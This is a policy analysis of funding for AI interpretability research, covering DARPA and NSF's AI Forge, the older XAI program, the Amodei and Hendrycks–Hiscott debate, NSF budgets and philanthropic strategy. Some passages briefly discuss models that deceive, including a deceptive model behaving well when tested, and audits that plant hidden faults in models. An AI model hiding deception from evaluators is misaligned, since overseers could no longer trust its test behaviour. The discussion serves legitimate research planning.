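Yao's award supports roughly one doctoral student. If overheads take a third of an AI Forge award, the remaining $1 million can pay eight to ten people $100,000 to $125,000 each for a year. Very few professors can hire that many good people at short notice for a single year, so the money will suit large groups that already have the staff, or teams that several universities form for the purpose.

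Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge. The main document is a five-page abstract. Riverside Research passes the proposals to a governing council, which chooses the teams for Pitch Day and then the winners. At the end, the teams demonstrate their results to the same council. GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors, including NSF, the Air Force and US Cyber Command, but does not name the council's members. Someone carries out a technical review, and it could matter a great deal whether that person knows why two circuits for one behaviour might barely overlap, because a polished demonstration can hide the problem.

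Because each university can submit only one proposal, part of the competition happens within the university. If a campus has a strong interpretability group and a strong computer security group, an administrator has to decide which one applies, and the council never sees the other idea. But a professor can help lead any number of proposals from other universities, so a group that isn't chosen can look for a partner elsewhere.

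Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part once the government approves them, and someone on an H-1B work visa may serve as technical lead. But only a leader or co-leader may present on Pitch Day, so the person who knows the method best may not be allowed to explain it to the council. In a field with so few senior academics, a rule like this can exclude a good team.

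Two of the terms suit the field well. Teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences, so other groups can run the code and look for mistakes. Applicants can also revise an unsuccessful idea and resubmit it if it fits a later call. GovSignals expects new calls about every six months.

DARPA promises "frontier-scale compute and models" but doesn't specify whether teams can see inside the models. In the first cycle, teams get access to models and computing through the cloud, and estimate how many credits they need. Credits for a commercial model normally buy only its answers. That is enough for the second challenge, but a team working on the first has to read and change activations. It could run an open model on rented machines, or use NDIF, the shared facility that NSF already funds. To study the companies' best models, it would need special access. That access is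 the most valuable thing the eight companies could contribute to mechanistic research, but it would be a bigger concession than credits.

### A different bet from XAI

AI Forge commits the government to much less at a time than XAI did. If a method fails, the project ends after twelve months. If somebody publishes a better benchmark in the meantime, the agencies can write it into the next call.

This flexibility is weak evidence of what DARPA thinks about interpretability in particular, because the same terms apply to all three areas. A funder that doubts today's methods will last would be expected to want such flexibility, but DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the announcement of 1 June, attributes the six-monthly revisions to the speed of AI research in general. The agencies might have chosen one-year projects even if they considered every method mature.

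The short projects make progress harder to measure. DARPA has announced no counterpart to XAI's independent evaluator or its psychology team. With one team tracing failures in agents and another studying circuits, the governing council will have to compare demonstrations without a common measure. The agencies could still fix this cheaply by using one or two early awards to build a test, such as finding hidden faults in unfamiliar models, and requiring later teams to take it.

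AI Forge may also provide much less support for this field than XAI did. If all $40 million went to projects at the first-cycle cap, it would fund 26. An even split among the three areas would leave eight or nine one-year projects for interpretability, compared with 44 team-years under XAI, which funded eleven teams over four years. This comparison is rough because the real split is unknown and the $40 million may not be the final total. But it does suggest that DARPA and NSF are trying the field out and have not yet committed to it on anything like XAI's terms.

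### What 130 universities prove

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information and writes that they validate an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the program. The responses probably do show demand, but the way DARPA collected them makes it unclear whether they also show capacity.

DARPA accepted one response per university, approved by a vice president for research or someone of similar rank, and refused responses from individual professors. University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* shows that the university gathered information about its expertise, infrastructure and past work for a single coordinated reply. The 130 responses therefore represent 130 institutions with some interest in at least one of three subjects. The count doesn't measure how many interpretability groups each institution has, or whether it has any.

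Responding also took little effort. Replies were limited to eight pages and did not commit the university to anything. DARPA was using them to build a register of interested universities, and Riverside Research posts its calls to members of the forum. A sensible administrator would have replied just to keep the option open.

The list of participants matches the field only loosely. In late August GovSignals listed 129 institutions, presumably the universities that had replied. They included MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and George Mason, which all have researchers working on interpretability, but also a medical research institute in Kansas. Stanford and Princeton were missing, as was Boston University, where two organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop worked in 2025.

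DARPA has better evidence in the replies to its request, which asked each university to rank interpretability, control and robustness by interest and to explain its expertise in each. DARPA said it would share the replies with members of the forum but not with the public. It could publish the totals without embarrassing anyone. If 60 universities ranked interpretability first and named senior people who work on it, the case for a larger program would be much stronger.

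The first call will give a firmer estimate of how many teams can do this work. If all 129 universities apply and divide evenly among the fifteen challenges, about nine proposals will address causal interpretability. Nine good proposals would be plenty for a program that makes several awards a year. It would help to know how many the reviewers considered worth funding, whether or not there was money for them, because that is the closest thing to a direct count of capable teams.

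### Is twelve months long enough?

A short project is enough for some work. An already staffed team could measure how much existing circuits change across samples of sentences, plant faults in a set of open models, or compare several auditing tools on the same cases. The field needs all of this work, and each task has a clear end point. A short project also limits the damage when a method goes out of date, as the original sparse autoencoder did within about a year.

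The first challenge is more difficult. A team would have to find a mechanism in a model, predict how it will behave in untried conditions, and show that the prediction holds. If the team spends two months hiring and setting up the computing, six finding the mechanism and two testing the predictions, it has two months left to fix problems and prepare the demonstration. Nobody outside the team will have repeated the result by then. The dispute about networks that combine card shuffles took about two years to settle.

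Requiring a demonstration at the end also influences what researchers attempt. A professor who must show the council something in a year will prefer a method that already partly works on a task she knows. She may avoid the riskier question of whether the method measures anything real, because a negative answer makes a poor demonstration. DARPA describes the projects as "high-risk, high-reward", which is accurate only if it rewards well-supported failures.

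The agencies' own schedule could also get in the way. They plan to revisit the challenges every six months, so a twelve-month project will normally run through two revisions. This does no harm if they only add questions, but if they drop a challenge halfway through a project, the team working on it will find it hard to win a second award, however good its results.

Frequent calls for proposals partly make up for the short projects, since a successful team can apply again. But to avoid a gap in salaries, the team would have to apply well before its first project ends, and so before it has its main results. The simplest improvement would be to keep the first year as it is and set aside money for a second year, which a team could get only if an independent group had run its code on a new model and got the same result.

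## Is it too early for large public programs, and what would waiting cost?

AI Forge commits the government to one year at a time. Some people think this is far too little, because AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. Others think interpretability already gets more money than its results justify.

### The case for moving now

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, makes three recommendations to the US government. The government should fund basic interpretability research and name the subject a "strategic priority" in the national plan for AI research. Its agencies should sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to look for and repair weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes use. When agencies buy AI for such uses, they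 should prefer systems that people can interpret. The memo gives no dollar figure for any of these recommendations.

The recommendations require very different things of the field. Agencies can give research grants now. The memo also suggests advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone builds one that meets a specification. These require a testable specification. The preference for buying more interpretable systems is the most demanding, because a purchasing officer would have to decide which of two systems is more interpretable and put a price on the difference. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that such a ranking is "currently challenging" and that standard metrics may be premature. Until those metrics exist, a vendor could probably win the preference with fluent explanations that have little to do with what its model computes.

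The best-known argument for urgency is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wants a "brain scan" for AI, a check-up that would reliably find a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to deceive. He bet strongly that the field would get there within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems equal to a country of geniuses could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy them without knowing how they work.

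Amodei wants many more academics and independent researchers to work on interpretability. He thinks the work suits them because it resembles basic science and much of it doesn't need a huge computing budget. However, he asks governments for chip export controls and rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, not for research grants. The export controls might give interpretability a year or two more to mature.

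The argument for grants also relies on a point economists have made about research in general, that companies underinvest when they can't keep the benefits to themselves. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing, makes this point and adds that companies neglect ideas that threaten their own products. Ted Codd, an IBM researcher, did early work on relational databases, which store information in linked tables, but IBM saw them as a threat to the database products it already sold. NSF and two military offices then paid for a working system at Berkeley, whose researchers gave away the source code, and relational databases became a multibillion-dollar industry.

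AI companies spend heavily on interpretability, so the gap is narrower than it was for databases. The gap is mostly in shared knowledge and independent checks, which companies have little reason to pay for. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially to gain a "unique advantage", so the company has a reason to keep some of its best results private.

Public funding is slow, though, so urgency is an awkward argument for it. DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) took about two years to get from idea to research. The memo's route would take at least as long. The White House would name the priority, its budget office would instruct the agencies, the agencies would include it in their budget requests, and Congress would vote. If the White House acted in early 2027, the first new money would probably arrive in the fiscal year that starts in October 2028, and a doctoral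 student hired with that money would finish in about 2033. If extremely powerful AI arrives in 2027, a new public program will come too late to prepare for it.

Supporters can reply that people will still need to understand the new models developers release after the first very powerful ones. They can also reply that agencies can move money they already have, which is quicker than waiting for Congress. Both replies are reasonable, but they are better arguments for steady funding over a decade than for a crash program.

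### The case that the goal is mistaken

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied to Amodei's essay a month later with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argue that large neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. Meteorologists forecast rain by studying larger patterns rather than following every molecule of air, and Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI researchers should do the same.

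Their best argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation will tend to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

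They also list methods that disappointed. One team spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and found that the components it had identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In another language model, BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded to other kinds. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from more than a decade of work "roughly nonexistent". They would let some research continue with fewer resources, but plan on the assumption that it won't succeed.

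The weather comparison is weaker than it looks, because biology also studies complex systems and has many useful explanations of single mechanisms. One small change in the haemoglobin molecule causes sickle-cell disease, and doctors can use that fact without a molecular account of the whole body. Likewise, an auditor may need to understand only what makes a model refuse a request, which requires compressing much less than the entire model.

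But good evidence supports the worry about unusual cases. The published circuit for Mary and John missed most of the model's errors until researchers added 63 attention heads, which made the explanation more accurate but also longer. Hendrycks and Hiscott predict this trade-off. A funder should therefore ask how long an explanation becomes once it covers the failures, though the trade-off doesn't make mechanistic explanation impossible.

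The list of disappointments includes saliency maps, which belong to the older tradition of Explainable AI rather than to mechanistic interpretability. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a fairer example, since Google DeepMind got disappointing results with them. The newsletter version of the article reports that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability as a whole, but the website version limits this to SAEs, which matches what DeepMind had announced at the time. Induction heads have held up for years, which weakens the claim of "roughly nonexistent". Companies' later use of internal methods in their safety reports also weakens it, though outsiders can't check that use.

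Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. Hendrycks has worked on this method, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. Like mechanistic interpretability, it studies a model's internals and intervenes on them, and some of it would count as mechanistic under Barez and colleagues' definition. A program officer who fully agreed with the critique could still fund a good deal of work on model internals by choosing projects that control or predict behaviour and turning down those that aim to reverse-engineer a whole network.

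### A poor measure with a large budget

A large program can also do damage by choosing the wrong measure of progress. Suppose DARPA had signed four-year contracts in 2024 that paid teams to reduce the reconstruction error of SAEs. Teams would have hired people, written software and trained students around that goal. In 2025 SAEBench showed that SAEs with better technical scores were not reliably more useful, but the program would still have had three years left and several dozen people whose jobs depended on reducing reconstruction error.

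The usual defence, that a flawed measure is better than none, has some merit because a public test gives critics something specific to criticize. But a benchmark is much safer when anyone can abandon it than when it is written into a contract, where changing the test may mean renegotiating with every team.

Delaying a program to build a better test has a downside too, and a rough calculation can show when the delay is worthwhile. The figures are invented, except for the size of the program, which is close to three years of DARPA's budget for XAI. An agency has $60 million and thinks there is a 40% chance that today's best test measures what the agency cares about. It can first spend $6 million and 18 months developing rival tests, which would raise the chance to 70%.

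start now: 0.4 × $60 million = $24 million well directed

test first: 0.7 × ($60 million − $6 million) = $37.8 million well directed

Testing first is better unless the 18-month delay destroys more than about a third of the program's value. If the new tests raised the chance only from 40% to 45%, the second figure would fall to $24.3 million, and almost any loss from delay would make it better to start at once. So the agency's decision depends mainly on whether it believes a modest sum can improve the tests. There is reason to think so, since small teams with ordinary grants found several serious flaws in existing measures.

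An agency can keep awarding investigator grants during the 18 months it waits for a test, so the people it will later need for the large program will still be in the field.

Critics also argue that the money could be better spent elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists itself writes that a strong safety strategy needs behavioral evaluations and control measures as well as interpretability. Such evaluations and measures can produce results sooner, and in AuditBench the tools that used only a model's outputs did best.

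Amodei replies that behaviour is an unreliable guide to deception, because a deceptive model would also behave well when tested. He compares such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists. This is a good reason to keep funding some work on internal methods, but it doesn't establish how much. The right amount also depends on the funder. If NSF's computer science reviewers reject an interpretability proposal, the money will probably go to another computer scientist, who may have no interest in AI safety. A foundation with a budget for AI safety can move a million dollars from interpretability to evaluations, so the comparison between the two matters much more there.

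### Does a field have to mature first?

The US government spent heavily on computer science in the early 1960s, when it barely existed as an academic subject. This is an important counterexample to an assumption behind much of this dispute, that a field should be mature before it receives heavy government funding.

ARPA (DARPA's name until 1972) set up an office for computing research in 1962 with $9 million, roughly $100 million at today's prices. Within two years, according to the National Research Council, ARPA was giving computer science research more money than all other federal agencies combined. In 1965, only six departments in the United States and Canada awarded computer science doctorates. There were 56 in 1975 and 148 in 1995. US universities awarded 19 of these doctorates in 1966 and more than 900 in 1995.

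ARPA did not do this alone. The fast-growing computer industry wanted to hire graduates, and NSF spent $66 million on university computing centres between 1958 and 1970. But ARPA's large research budget came before most of the departments existed, so the agency evidently did not wait for a workforce.

The way ARPA spent the money mattered as much as the sum. The National Research Council reports that its contracts ran for several years, which let students count on support until they finished their doctorates. The computing office brought its researchers together every year to present and debate results, and held separate conferences for graduate students. A program manager with a good idea had to convince only the head of the office and the director of ARPA, without peer review.

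DARPA still assesses programs with questions written by George Heilmeier, who became its director only in 1975. ARPA, as the agency was first called, had therefore funded the founding decade of academic computer science without requiring the mid-term and final "exams" that his questions ask for. The National Research Council describes a more formal style under Heilmeier and strong pressure for work with quick applications. Some of the agency's basic research moved to NSF during the 1970s. An interpretability program that started with Heilmeier's questions would be copying DARPA as it ran after computer science was already a working field.

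The comparison with interpretability fails in several ways. By 1962 computer hardware was fairly stable. The National Research Council credits this stability with making a research community possible, because people at different universities could work on common problems. Interpretability researchers study models that companies replace every few months. Their closest equivalents to stable hardware are open models and the basic operation of reading and changing activations, and NSF's shared facility already provides both.

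Success was also easier to see than it is in interpretability. ARPA's largest computing project of the decade, Project MAC at MIT, received $25 million between 1963 and 1970 to develop time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. The project's second system eventually served 300 users simultaneously. People could tell whether it worked by trying it at a terminal, without a theory of measurement, whereas a proposed circuit in a neural network can look equally convincing whether it is right or wrong.

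Industry competes harder for graduates than it did then. Among new computer science PhDs in 1970 whose first jobs were known, 56% went to universities and 36% to companies, according to the National Research Council's history. By 1995 the shares were 37% and 48%. A public program that trained interpretability researchers today might lose more of them to companies than ARPA did, although their work there would still have some value.

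The history is also biased towards successes. The National Research Council says that it works from selected examples, and the Internet is one of them. It mentions only briefly that the government cut back machine translation research when early progress was poor. A program manager in the 1960s couldn't have known which of her projects would succeed. Successful projects often took decades to produce results, and someone who accepts Amodei's timetable may not be willing to wait that long.

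The ARPA precedent still shows that a shortage of professors is a poor reason to wait, since stable funding can help create them. It gives much less support to a mission program with numerical targets, because ARPA's funding in its first decade was closer to a set of long, unusually generous grants to good groups, plus shared machines.

### Can researchers count on the money?

A plan of that kind needs funders who keep paying, and the US government's recent record is mixed. Many researchers expect a fall in federal science funding in 2027, but Congress has not decided on one. For NSF, the position looks like this:

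| NSF budget | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | $3.9 billion | $4 billion |
| House of Representatives | Agreed to $8.8 billion | $7 billion, approved by a subcommittee in April |
| Senate | Agreed to $8.8 billion | A modest increase, proposed in November |
| Outcome | About $8.8 billion | Undecided in early December 2026 |

For 2026, the president asked for a 57% cut and Congress cut about 3%, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* (January 2026). The Senate had planned to increase basic research funding across the government by 2.4%, according to an analysis quoted in Higher Ed Dive's *Senate advances bills rejecting Trump’s efforts to slash research funding*. For 2027, *House panel reins in Trump’s proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) puts the president's proposed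 cut at 54% and the House's at 20%. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that senators want a small increase instead.

If the two chambers split the difference between a 20% cut and a flat budget, NSF would lose 10%, but nobody can rely on that guess. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns against cuts, warns that the rules protecting research money are as unsettled as the amounts.

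The rules matter because a budget from Congress doesn't guarantee that a particular project survives. In *President Trump aimed to cut science funding*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Riddle (2026) points out that programs the administration had already cut will not necessarily return now that Congress has restored the money. One NASA astrophysicist told her he had spent a year unsure whether he would keep his job. A tenured professor can get through a year like that, but a postdoc on a two-year contract will probably take a job at a company.

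NSF has also shifted money between its directorates in a way that matters for interpretability. Joel Widder, who has spent his career advocating for the agency, compares the directorates in Widder (2026), in *IMHO*. NSF's main research account was $7.18 billion in both 2024 and 2026, but the directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships grew by 46%, to $901 million, while the six traditional research directorates, one of which includes computer science, lost 16%. Congress had told NSF not to let any directorate fall by more than 5%, but all six did.

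The head of the growing directorate spoke for NSF when it announced AI Forge. So NSF is spending more on programs that start from a practical need and less through the divisions that traditionally fund professors' own ideas. Interpretability is better prepared for funding from those divisions, but researchers who apply for it will face more competition even if NSF's total spending stays flat.

NSF has also started a new kind of award for X-Labs, independent research organisations that receive money as they reach milestones. It plans to spend $1.5 billion on them over ten years, an average of $150 million a year, or about 2% of its research account. Teams will work full-time and run their own operations. The USC Department of Contracts and Grants (2026) told its researchers that NSF will choose a topic for each call and use other transaction agreements, which are flexible contracts that avoid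 many of the rules for ordinary grants.

A full-time interpretability team with its own engineers could maintain software, or build a secret set of models with planted faults, much better than a professor with three students. But NSF wants X-Labs teams to go beyond publications and datasets and produce "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment". A start-up that sells tools for inspecting models would fit that description, but an independent examiner would fit badly, because its results would lose credibility if it took investment from the companies whose models it tested. Buntz (2026) reports in *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough‘* that quantum systems are among the announced focus areas, but interpretability doesn't appear to be one yet.

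X-Labs could make the shortage of academics worse. The teams work outside universities, so a professor who joined one full-time would have to stop teaching and supervising. If NSF chose interpretability as a topic, a couple of large awards could draw away a noticeable share of the field's senior people.

The wait between a call for proposals and the first payment is another risk for a small group. XAI started work about nine months after its call, and AI Forge had announced no winners two months after its first deadline. Congress has made the timing less predictable, since an agency on temporary funding has good reason to delay new awards until it knows its budget.

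On the other hand, *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) reviews twenty years of budgets and concludes that the appropriations committees in Congress never stopped defending NSF, even as its standing in the executive branch collapsed. If that continues, public money for the field will probably keep coming, but late and in amounts that nobody can predict a year ahead.

### What this means for a philanthropy

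A foundation that has supported interpretability since the early 2020s might reasonably think its job is done, since public agencies now fund the field and it could use its money to start something new. Whether it should withdraw, reduce or redirect its support depends on how well public money replaces it.

So far, public funding replaces little of what foundations provide. If Open Philanthropy stopped supporting the group at Northeastern University, NSF's facility there would still run, but it might lose some of the people who know best how to use it. Unlike AI Forge, a foundation can also support a good researcher of any nationality for as long as a doctorate takes.

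If existing funders leave early, a laboratory can't count on replacing their money with public grants when it needs to. If a group applies for a public grant every nine months and has a 25% chance each time, the chance that it still has no grant after three attempts, or 27 months, is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. With a success rate of 9%, close to the European Research Council's, that chance is 75%. Few groups can keep their staff together for more than two years without a grant.

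A foundation could deal with this more cheaply by promising ten groups $500,000 each, payable only if their applications for public funding fail. At a 42% failure rate, the promise would cost $2.1 million on average, compared with $5 million to renew all ten grants. But a single budget cut by Congress could cause most of the applications to fail at once, so the foundation would have to keep the full $5 million in reserve. It should also require the groups to apply, because otherwise some will rely on the foundation's money instead.

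The money this frees would do the most good where public funding is weakest. The field needs competing tests before an agency writes one into a large contract, and a foundation could pay for several within months, without waiting for Congress to vote. It could also fund replications and software engineers shared by several university groups. The Office of Naval Research played a similar role for ARPA in the 1960s. According to the National Research Council, the office gave small contracts to promising researchers, some of whom ARPA later supported on a much larger scale.

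The foundation could reasonably cut some of its funding now. It is probably adding little where a company already pays for the same line of work or a public grant covers the same student. It might also stop paying for new SAE designs that nobody has compared with a simple baseline. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that support should depend on a method's record, and a foundation can act on that without leaving the field.

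The foundation may also eventually have scientific reasons to stop funding interpretability. If two careful blind tests showed that teams with access to a model's internals found no more faults than teams without it, the case for interpretability as a safety tool would be much weaker, and the foundation would do better to fund evaluations. It should agree on that condition with its grantees beforehand. Otherwise, if it leaves suddenly, public agencies may conclude that the whole field has failed, even if the foundation had only changed its priorities.

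A foundation that leaves because public money has taken over should do so only after the new funder has started paying. In 1951 the Office of Naval Research planned to cut the yearly budget of Whirlwind, an early computer at MIT, from $1.15 million to $250,000. The project survived because the Air Force happened to need a computer for air defence. DARPA, by contrast, supported the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, for seven years and transferred it in 1975 to another defence agency that was ready to run it. A foundation can arrange a similar handover by tying its last payment to the start of the public grant and giving doctoral students already in the laboratory enough money to finish.
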